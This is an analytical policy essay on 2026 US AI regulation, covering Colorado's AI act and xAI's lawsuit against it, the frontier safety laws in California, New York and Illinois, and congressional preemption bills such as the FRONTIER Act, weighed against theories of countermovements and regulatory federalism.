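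The lawsuit continued after the repeal. The department had attacked the duty to prevent discrimination and the diversity exemption, so it would probably need a new complaint to challenge the replacement. Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). By November 16 xAI had not asked for an injunction, and the only new item on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Chung's order will keep the attorney general from enforcing it until after a ruling on xAI's motion.

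### The lawsuit and local pressure as causes

Colorado officials had been trying to change the act since the day Polis signed it. xAI recounted most of this history in its complaint. The company wanted to show that even the state's leaders thought the act was flawed, but it cited dated public documents:

- May 2024: Polis signs the act with "reservations" and warns that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation.
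- June 2024: Polis, Weiser and the act's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, announce that they want to revise it.
- May 2025: Polis, Weiser, three of the state's members of Congress and Denver's mayor ask legislators to delay the act until January 2027.
- August 2025: The special session postpones it to June 2026.
- March 2026: Polis releases a plan to replace bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with transparency notices.

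The plan came out before xAI sued, and the final law follows the plan's general approach. Rodriguez, who had introduced the original act, also sponsored the replacement. The lawsuit therefore cannot be the reason Colorado's leaders wanted a weaker law, or the reason for much of what they put in it.

The lawsuit could still explain why legislators succeeded in amending the act in May 2026. Ballard Spahr (2026) counts two years and three legislative sessions of attempts. No one had introduced a rewrite when xAI sued, or even by late April, but legislators then passed one within two weeks. However, Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the original act, told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" and predicted a rewrite. The June 30 start date would also have forced legislators to act or delay again. Chung's order relieved that pressure,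 because after April 27 they knew that Weiser would not enforce the act that summer. They replaced it anyway, so the lawsuit probably had at most a modest effect on the timing.

Federal pressure in general may have mattered more than this one case. Goodwin lists the Trump administration's preemption efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to form the bipartisan committee behind the changes. But the list is weak evidence of causes, because it also includes a European agreement from May 2026, which came too late to prompt a committee whose recommendations legislators adopted that month. Local and national pressure also overlapped, since Polis's complaint about a patchwork in 2024 was the same argument that supporters of the moratorium made a year later.

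### How far the case belongs to the safety contest

Colorado's act had no rules on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so people could easily oppose it while supporting frontier safety laws. Musk publicly backed SB 1047, California's frontier safety bill, in 2024, so his company's lawsuit is weak evidence of an accelerationist campaign.

The case still matters to safety advocates because opponents of state AI laws used Colorado as a leading example, and some of xAI's arguments could apply to laws on frontier AI. If a court accepted that the First Amendment bars a state from forcing developers to disclose how they manage the risk of discrimination, a company could argue the same about the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. The episode is good evidence about the dispute over who may regulate AI, but weak evidence about how safety advocates and accelerationists respond to each other.

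### Challenges to frontier safety laws

No one appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court by early December 2026. The closest case concerns another California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to reveal information about their training data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025. A federal judge refused to block the law in March, finding that the company had not shown it would expose trade secrets (Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025)). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

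Companies have had little reason to sue over the frontier laws so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have each supported at least one of them, and compliance costs less than it would have under SB 1047. New York's law is not yet in force, so a challenge to it may still come. A company seeking an early injunction now against SB 53, in force since January 2026, would have to explain its delay, which xAI failed to do in Minnesota.

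Critics of AI companies have also turned to the courts. On November 12, 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A few days later, California sued OpenAI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

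## Preemption bills in Congress, 2026

By early December 2026 neither Trump's order nor a lawsuit had displaced a state frontier safety law, so supporters of a single national rule still needed a statute. The 2025 moratorium had failed, and its supporters needed some Democratic votes in the Senate. Over the following year they therefore began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

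### The March framework and Blackburn's draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had requested in December. It changed no law, but it urged Congress to replace the states' differing rules with a federal rulebook, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that technology companies and venture capitalists praised it. Legislators in states with leading AI laws objected that they would no longer be able to enforce their rules on safety and discrimination.

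Senator Blackburn, who had ended the 2025 compromise, wrote the first legislative text for such a rulebook, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Her discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, covered consumer safety, children, online platforms' liability and intellectual property. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would have limited state rules on AI development but left states some consumer protection powers. In 2025 she had said that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own, and her draft would have limited state rules and created federal protections at the same time.

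### The Great American AI Act

On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, released the first bipartisan bill, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI, the think tank where Bullock works, called it a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". A year earlier, Obernolte had supported the moratorium, and Trahan had attacked it and wanted stronger oversight of AI.

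Trahan secured federal safety rules in the draft for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would have taken place twice a year. Violating the bill's safety requirements would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day. Other parts of the draft dealt with AI education, the workforce and cybersecurity.

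Obernolte got three years of preemption, during which states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists two California laws that the draft would have preempted, at least in part: AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging in court, and SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated content. Trahan's staff argued that AB 2013 burdened startups and open-source developers because it had no size threshold.

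Accounts differed on whether the draft would override state frontier safety laws. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call found that the text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three. That second reading is more convincing, because the three laws regulate how companies develop models.

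Tech Times reported that labor unions and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" (see Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*). Within a week a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). House Democrats already had a panel considering which AI policies to take up if they won a majority in November. That gave them a reason to reject a deal they might be able to improve on within months.

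Safety groups liked some of the draft's rules but not its preemption of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the minimum standards that states had set into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". LawAI thought Congress should reject the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

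Some supporters of preemption also accepted that they would have to make concessions. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan deal, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and then released a 74-page bill that kept only the parts on frontier models. They announced the FRONTIER Act on July 21 and introduced it two days later as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

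| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
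| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Hire a federally licensed organization to assess the company's safety continually and report at least every six months |

Much of this comes from the states. The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as SB 53, and its list of reportable incidents is very similar. The 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and the annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation. A company that filed an incident report ten days late could owe about $10 million. State attorneys general who opted in could receive the reports and sue under the federal law.

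The bill would also go beyond any of the three state laws. SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety commitments, but under the FRONTIER Act a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for every framework. The licensed organization would also judge whether the largest companies' frameworks and safeguards were good enough, whereas the annual audit covers only whether a company followed its framework.

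The organization would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss on a simple calculation would be $1 billion, and the model could pass if its expected benefits were greater. Safety advocates may find that too permissive, because the company and its customers would get much of the benefit while the public bore much of the risk.

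The commerce secretary could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If the danger left no time for a hearing, the secretary could act first and hear the company afterward. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds by any other means, a limit that companies may value.

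The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

### Which state laws would fall

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development in general. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers only three subjects:

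- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- outside audits and assessments of that work;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

No state could "adopt or enforce" a law on these subjects that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules on how people and businesses use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on government purchases and use of AI. The clause would no longer preempt AB 2013, because the training data summary that law requires has little to do with catastrophic risk. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

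SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework falls within the first subject. Whether it would survive depends on the meaning of "new". If "new" means created after Congress acts, California could keep its current law but not strengthen it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. However, the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. A court would give the text more weight than a summary by a sponsor's staff, but the word "enforce" suggests that the clause covers existing laws too. Congress could settle the question by deleting one word or adding a date.

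If the clause does displace SB 53, some companies would no longer have to publish a framework. California requires one from a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $700 million on AI development over three years. Under the federal bill, that company would not count as a large developer, because it has spent less than $1 billion, so it would have to produce only model reports and incident reports. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same period would instead gain a federal duty that California does not impose.

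The preemption clause would take effect when the bill became law, but large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework. During that year they might have no legal duty to publish or follow one.

The RAISE Act's duty to report incidents to New York within 72 hours falls within the third subject. On the sponsors' reading, New York could no longer require those reports, but its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal ones, which have the same deadline. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving them, so there could be a gap here too. After that, New York would lose little information, but it could no longer change the rule, for example by shortening the deadline to 48 hours or adding a new kind of incident to the list, even if a serious accident showed the need.

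The clause also extends furthest beyond the federal rules in its third subject, incident reporting. The other two subjects concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models, while the third covers safety incidents "involving an AI model" of any size. A state could therefore be unable to require incident reports from the maker of a small model that the federal law did not regulate.

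The clause leaves out two subjects that matter to safety advocates. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive because it is not about audits or a developer's own reports. The clause also does not mention rules against releasing a dangerous model, the central rule in SB 1047. A company could still argue that such a rule was impliedly preempted because it interfered with the commerce secretary's emergency power, much as Honda successfully argued in *Geier*. But the bill preempts state law only in fields where it has rules of its own, and a state could reasonably argue that Congress had left this field open.

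### The response and the committees

The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the act (Capitol Releases). Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called the act the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted improvements (Capitol Releases).

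Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Jay Obernolte's office defended preemption in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) as the way to get one national standard and avoid a patchwork of state laws.

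The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms dealt with electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

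### The Senate talks

In September, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

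A federal duty of care and a federal power to block releases would revive the two main ideas in SB 1047. Cruz's part in the talks is a clear change from his 2025 proposal, which would have paid states to stop enforcing AI laws and offered no safety standard. But the senators had published no text, and they disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had also canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

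### A demand for a ban

Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objected that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

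Congress is the natural place for supporters of a ban to seek one, whatever happens in the states, because a state has little power over a company that trains a model elsewhere and never sells it. Their bill draws more on the 2023 call for a pause than on the state transparency laws. It could still help the sponsors of milder bills, because a company worried about a ban may be more willing to accept yearly audits.

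### Trump on guardrails

Trump could veto any of these bills. He had taken a small step toward oversight in early June, when he signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. His statements in the autumn did not move steadily in either direction:

- September 14: He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).
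- October 4: He announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).
- Early November: He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).
- November 19: He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

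Trump had moved from denying the danger to saying that someone should manage it, but he had not endorsed binding rules for developers. The task force gives intelligence officials a larger role but doesn't change companies' legal duties. He might sign a bill like the FRONTIER Act if its supporters presented it as national security policy that also removed state rules. After his November 19 remark, he seems less likely to sign one that added federal duties and left state rules in place.

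### The midterms and Trahan's floor

Trahan proposed a bill of that second kind on the same day, November 19. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and she called for turning the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast. New York could then shorten its reporting deadline, and Illinois could keep its audit even if Congress weakened the federal one.

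A floor would take away most of what Obernolte had gained from the compromise. Companies would keep only modest advantages, such as uniform minimum standards and perhaps less pressure on other states to act. Trahan made the offer once her party no longer needed Republicans to bring a bill to a vote, which suggests that she had accepted a ceiling in the summer only to get a deal.

Unfinished bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get votes, which will end any chance of passing a moratorium by simple majority in a reconciliation bill. Supporters of a ceiling could try to add one to a defense or spending bill before January, as House leaders did in 2025, but Democrats are about to take over both chambers and have little reason to help pass it.

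The new majority will find it easier to block preemption than to pass safety rules. Democrats will need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. If nothing passes, the three state laws stay in force and other states can add to them. Safety advocates who mainly want to protect state laws have gained the most from the midterms. Those who want federal power to stop a dangerous model still need a deal with Republicans. Accelerationists can prevent a strict federal law, but they have lost their best chance to pass a weak one.

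### Whether state laws gave safety advocates bargaining power

Only some safety advocates could be described as "returning to Congress." Americans for Responsible Innovation had worked there all along, and in June it was trying to stop a bill. The members who wrote the federal proposals included much of what advocates had won in the states, but that does not mean advocates had left the states to seek a better result in Washington.

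The state laws improved the advocates' position. In 2024, rejecting a weak federal bill would have left them with no binding rules, but by the summer of 2026 they could reject one and still have enforceable laws in three states. The June draft came about a week after Illinois passed the strictest of the three, and the FRONTIER Act borrows from each. Its sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause after groups that favored safety rules refused to support the draft.

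This bargaining power has limits, because the three laws are similar and fairly cheap to follow. A company would not accept federal emergency orders just to escape them, but it might do so to prevent stricter ones. Illinois has shown that states will keep adding requirements, so the threat of further state laws probably matters more than the laws already in force. A ceiling is valuable to companies mainly because it would end that threat.

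Other pressures could have produced the same bills. Republicans needed Democratic votes whatever the states did, and they had learned from the failures of 2025 that they could not easily get around the Senate. AI models had also become more capable, and Trahan cited growing threats to national security when she released the June draft. The borrowed wording shows that states shaped the content of the federal bills, but it is weaker evidence that they caused Congress to take up the subject.

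Organizations that want safety rules disagree about what they would accept in return:

| Organization | Preemption it would accept |
|---|---|
| AVERI | A narrow ceiling, if the bill has strong auditing rules |
| LawAI | Narrower preemption than in the June draft, with stronger federal powers |
| Alliance for Secure AI | None in the June draft; wants federal protections at least equal to what they displace |
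| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No ceiling of the June kind; still objects to preemption in the FRONTIER Act |

The groups most willing to accept a federal ceiling tend to value something that only the federal government can readily provide, such as a national licensing system for auditors or an official with the power to stop a model. Carson objected that technology changes faster than Congress acts, so a standard that looks strong when it passes could soon be out of date, and states would not be allowed to improve on it. A ceiling that expired after three years would partly address this objection, but the FRONTIER Act dropped the three-year limit when it narrowed the preemption clause.

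## Explanations that do not depend on a countermovement

AI companies could have sought a moratorium in 2025 and a federal ceiling in 2026 without belonging to any movement. A firm that sells the same product in fifty states has an ordinary business reason to want one set of rules, and lobbyists of every kind prefer to work where officials are sympathetic to them. If these motives explain the record as well as the rivalry between safety advocates and accelerationists does, a good fit with the countermovement predictions would be only weak evidence of a countermovement.

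### How carmakers came to want a federal standard

The classic business explanation comes from a 1985 article by E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, "Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution", on how American environmental law became federal. Its main claim, as DeShazo and Freeman (2007) summarize it in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, is that the first important federal air pollution laws came about partly because the car and soft coal industries faced state laws that were growing stricter and threatened to conflict. Both therefore sought uniform federal standards that would displace the state ones.

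California passed a law in 1959 that led to the country's first emission standards for cars. Carmakers opposed any program that might raise costs or reduce sales, and called for more research, according to EBSCO. But by 1965 they had announced plans to comply with California's exhaust rules, and federal officials cited those plans as evidence that the rest of the country could have similar controls. Congress passed a law that year providing for national standards.

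Congress displaced state rules in 1967, not in the 1965 act. At first it favored preempting all 50 states, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). California's delegation then won an exception by pointing to the state's pollution and its early work on the problem. The National Academies quote the reasoning that this compromise would leave carmakers facing "only one potential variation". The business explanation therefore fits the 1967 act better than the 1965 one, which gave carmakers a federal rule without protecting them from state rules.

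A company might change its mind about federal law as more states pass their own rules. Suppose a federal rule would cost the company $10 million a year, and each state rule costs it $4 million. With two state rules, the company pays $8 million and has no reason to want a federal one. A third raises the cost to $12 million, so a federal ceiling replacing the state rules would save $2 million. A federal floor would save nothing, because the state rules would remain in force.

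The number of states with laws is a weaker explanation in the case of frontier AI, because the California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that the third cost companies far less than the first. The other half of the 1985 argument, about rules that keep getting stricter, fits better, since a developer that can accept all three laws may still fear that a fourth will be stricter.

This explanation and the countermovement explanation lead to different expectations:

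| | If companies want cheap, uniform rules | If a countermovement is reacting to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| What sends them to Congress | Costly state rules, passed or likely, whoever proposed them | Progress by safety advocates, or a defeat at their hands |
| Who pushes hardest | Companies with the highest compliance costs | People and groups most committed to faster AI development |
| Response to a new state law that copies an existing one | Little opposition | Opposition, because the rival has won again |
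| Response to a moderate federal law with a ceiling | Comply, and lobby over details | Campaign to weaken or repeal it |

The business explanation better accounts for the timing of OpenAI's request for preemption, which came soon after the veto of SB 1047. A company worried about the cost of future state laws has reason to seek preemption even if it has not lost a fight over a state bill.

The attack on Alex Bores is harder to explain this way. New York had already rewritten the RAISE Act to match California's law, so defeating Bores could not make the rules more uniform. Companies might welcome the attack if it deterred other legislators, but singling out one of a law's authors for punishment is more typical of a conflict between movements.

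### Why demand for a federal law may not produce one

DeShazo and Freeman extended the 1985 argument to climate policy and argued that both sides had a reason to go to Congress. State climate laws led industry to seek a single preemptive rule, while environmentalists found those laws inadequate and also wanted federal action. They called this convergence "hitting the regulatory sweet spot". They also drew on an older argument that states want federal minimums when harm crosses their borders or when they fear losing business to states with weaker rules.

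Similarly, AI companies in 2026 wanted relief from state laws, and some safety advocates wanted powers that no state has. A catastrophe caused by a model trained in Texas could also harm people in Illinois. Safety advocates would therefore have had reasons to seek a federal law even if accelerationists had never gone to Congress.

DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass climate legislation with a cap-and-trade system soon, but it never did. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston 2014) attributes the failure to regional interests. Limits on carbon dioxide would have favored the minority of states with plentiful hydroelectric and nuclear power and disadvantaged the majority, which burned more coal and gas. Both sides wanted a federal law, but there were not enough votes to pass one, and the same has been true of AI so far.

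Johnston also disputes the usual account of the laws that did pass. He argues that the Clean Air Act of 1970 appealed to older industrial states because it imposed standards on cleaner, less developed states that competed with them for factories. This explanation fits frontier AI less well, because California's law already applies to a Texas developer that wants Californian customers. A national version would give California companies little extra protection from out-of-state rivals.

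The car case also continued after 1967. Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, counts at least nine rounds of emission standards, in which California usually acted first and the federal government followed within a year or two. Other states could choose California's rules or the federal ones but could not write their own. Carlson argues that the 1985 theory does not explain state action on climate change, and that the influence ran the other way, from federal law to the state. Federal law gave California a special role, and the state used the expertise it had built to regulate greenhouse gases.

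Federal law helped California in a smaller way with AI, when SB 1047 took its computing threshold from Biden's executive order. But Congress has not given any state a special role in regulating AI. If the FRONTIER Act made an exception like the one carmakers had to accept, AI companies would face two sets of rules, and California could keep tightening its own.

### State laws as a way to get Congress's attention

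A state legislator might want to provoke companies into asking for a federal law. *Against Preemption* (Hills 2007) argues that Congress tends to avoid divisive questions, leaving them to agencies while it concentrates on constituent services. When a state regulates a business, the business has a reason to ask Congress to override the state, and Congress then has to discuss a subject it would rather ignore.

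From this argument, Hills concludes that courts should be reluctant to find that a federal statute preempts state law, so that businesses have to go back to Congress and ask openly for preemption. He reasons that businesses have steadier incentives to seek preemption than their opponents have to resist it, so Congress is more likely to take up the issue if the burden is on business. Opponents also tend to rely on publicity, which makes the debate more visible.

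A judge who followed Hills might conclude, for example, that the FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" did not clearly displace SB 53, because SB 53 already existed. Companies that disagreed would have to persuade Congress to displace it explicitly, and California's supporters could oppose them in public.

Hills's theory explains why people who wanted a national AI law put so much effort into the states. Newsom and OpenAI's lobbyists both hoped that state laws would lead to a national standard, so they were using one level of government to influence another. The countermovement predictions explain little of this tactic because they deal mainly with where a side goes after it loses or its rival moves.

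Opponents of preemption were more persistent than Hills's argument suggests. Publicity mattered to them, as he predicted, but safety groups also kept returning to Congress whenever their rivals did. The prediction that rivals will follow each other fits this behavior better, although many defenders of state laws were not safety advocates.

Companies also do not have to seek an open debate, as the attempt to pass the 2025 moratorium in a budget bill showed. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing the kind of law that Hills expects to force issues onto the national agenda.

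### What the drone industry learned

*Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting* (Yue and Wang, 2023) tested whether a young industry seeks help from a higher level of government after a lower one restricts it. Yue and Wang followed four American trade associations for makers and users of small drones in all 50 states from 2013 to 2019. They found 797 local bans in 27 states, mostly on flying over places such as parks, schools and public events. By 2019, 16 states had passed laws overriding some or all local drone rules.

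States with many drone bans might attract lobbyists for reasons other than the bans, so Yue and Wang used wind to separate out the bans' effect. Drones are more likely to crash on windy days, and crashes lead to bans. In 2016, for example, West Hollywood imposed a ban after a drone hit power lines on a windy day and cut off electricity to hundreds of homes. But a windy year does not otherwise give a trade association reason to hire a lobbyist.

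After adjusting for such differences, they found that the associations hired more lobbyists in state capitals when more localities had bans, and that states with more of these lobbyists were more likely to override local rules. An increase from zero to five bans was associated with about 0.3 more lobbyists where the state as a whole voted much more Republican than the places with bans, and with slightly fewer lobbyists where the difference was small. The averages are low because the associations lobbied in only 14 states.

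The associations also put more effort into states that had already overridden local rules on electronic cigarettes or the sharing economy. Pralle had described campaigners learning over many years which arenas suited them, but Yue and Wang think a new industry can learn faster by watching what happens to others. In 2024, Adam Thierer similarly cited Congress's limits on internet taxes as a precedent for an AI moratorium. Yue and Wang also tested whether associations learned from drone companies' successes in other states, but that effect disappeared once they considered all three influences together.

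An industry also has to learn what it can ask for. Yue and Wang note that by 2020 more than 90% of states had overridden local rules on ridesharing, a popular service, but only 13% of states with fracking had overridden local rules on fracking. They also describe campaigners for preschool education who failed with an ambitious federal plan and did better with smaller proposals in the states.

The change from the 2025 moratorium to the much narrower FRONTIER Act fits this pattern of learning. Countermovement theory explains why a defeated side might switch arenas, but here the supporters of preemption kept working through Congress and changed their proposal.

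The drone study is less useful for explaining OpenAI's 2026 endorsement of Illinois's frontier law. It implies that a company facing rules in Democratic states would concentrate on a Republican Congress. OpenAI's choice better fits the prediction that a side blocked in one venue will try another, though the fit is imperfect.

Drone companies also had an easier task. A state legislature can usually take away a city's power with an ordinary majority and the governor's signature, while Congress in practice needs 60 Senate votes to override a state through normal legislation.

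### Going where allies hold office

A simpler explanation is that each side takes its case to the governments its party allies run. Yue and Wang cite John Constantelos's 2010 study of lobbying in the United States and Canada after the financial crisis. It found that partisan ideology was among the best predictors of whether groups shifted between levels of government.

The broad outline of the AI dispute fits an explanation based on party control. Democratic governors signed all three frontier safety laws, while a Republican White House and Republican leaders in Congress made the main attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Party control also explains why Lori Trahan switched from supporting a federal ceiling to supporting a floor after Democrats won the House. Her opponents had not moved to a new arena before she switched, so countermovement theory does little to explain the change.

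Party control explains the fight over SB 1047 less well. Democrats controlled California's government, so a side that went only where its own party governed would have expected little from Sacramento. Opponents fought the bill there anyway and won a veto from a Democratic governor. This fits the prediction that a side will follow its rival into a venue where the rival is close to winning.

The Republican split is a bigger problem for explanations based on party. Republican governors and Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium that their party's leaders wanted, and no Republican in the Illinois House voted against that state's frontier AI bill. The office a Republican held often mattered as much as party, because governors and attorneys general had state powers to defend, while the president had a national policy to promote.

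Accelerationists' allies could be the politicians who agree with them, whatever their party. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence of agreement is how a politician votes on AI. It needs earlier evidence, such as the politician's record on technology or past donors.

The bipartisan bills of 2026 weaken the party-control explanation less than they might seem to. Republicans could not pass preemption on their own, which gave Obernolte a reason to find Democratic partners. But party control does not explain why Trahan agreed to work with him when many House Democrats preferred to wait for the midterms.

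The new Congress will allow a better test. If party control matters most, accelerationists should put less effort into Congress after January 2027 and more into the White House, federal agencies and Republican-led states. If they behave like a countermovement, they should keep fighting in Congress as long as safety advocates could pass a bill there.

### Research on AI preemption

Scholars have barely begun to apply these theories to AI preemption. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured where AI companies and safety groups lobby and compared the results with the predictions of theories of venues, federalism or movements. Most of the literature describes the law or argues about what it should be.

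*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that the Constitution bars federal agencies from preempting state authority over AI or using funding to pressure states. It relies partly on a Supreme Court decision that struck down a federal law preventing New Jersey from repealing its own ban on sports betting. The argument is useful against an order like Trump's, but it goes too far as a general rule because valid federal regulations can preempt state law.

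*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) comes closer to federalism theory. It uses "digital federalism" to describe states' experiments with different mixes of accountability, rights and incentives for innovation. But its cases concern governments' own use of AI, most often in state-level social policy and health care, and it does not test why anyone chose a particular arena.

Other work mentions the preemption dispute in passing. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which is mainly about managing the digital identities of AI systems, treats the 99–1 vote as a signal that Congress was not prepared to end state authority over AI. That reads too much into the vote, because preemption had real support that the tally did not show. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger point that state laws have outlasted a change of administration that Biden's executive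 order did not survive.

A researcher could adapt the drone study by comparing companies instead of state capitals, since there is only one Congress to lobby. SB 53 places most of its duties on large frontier developers. If compliance costs drive the demand for preemption, those companies should have increased their federal lobbying after September 2025 by more than smaller developers did. If commitment to faster AI matters more, the increase should be largest among investors and firms that had already campaigned against AI rules, even when SB 53 cost them nothing.

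### Whether accelerationism is a movement

The case for calling accelerationism a movement rests on a shared aim and lasting organizations. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI would cause deaths, which is a moral claim about the whole technology rather than a complaint about one bill. Among those who share his aim, Leading the Future spends across many elections, and think tank writers supplied arguments against state AI rules before most companies asked for preemption. Together, the shared aim and the organizations meet Meyer and Staggenborg's definition of a countermovement.

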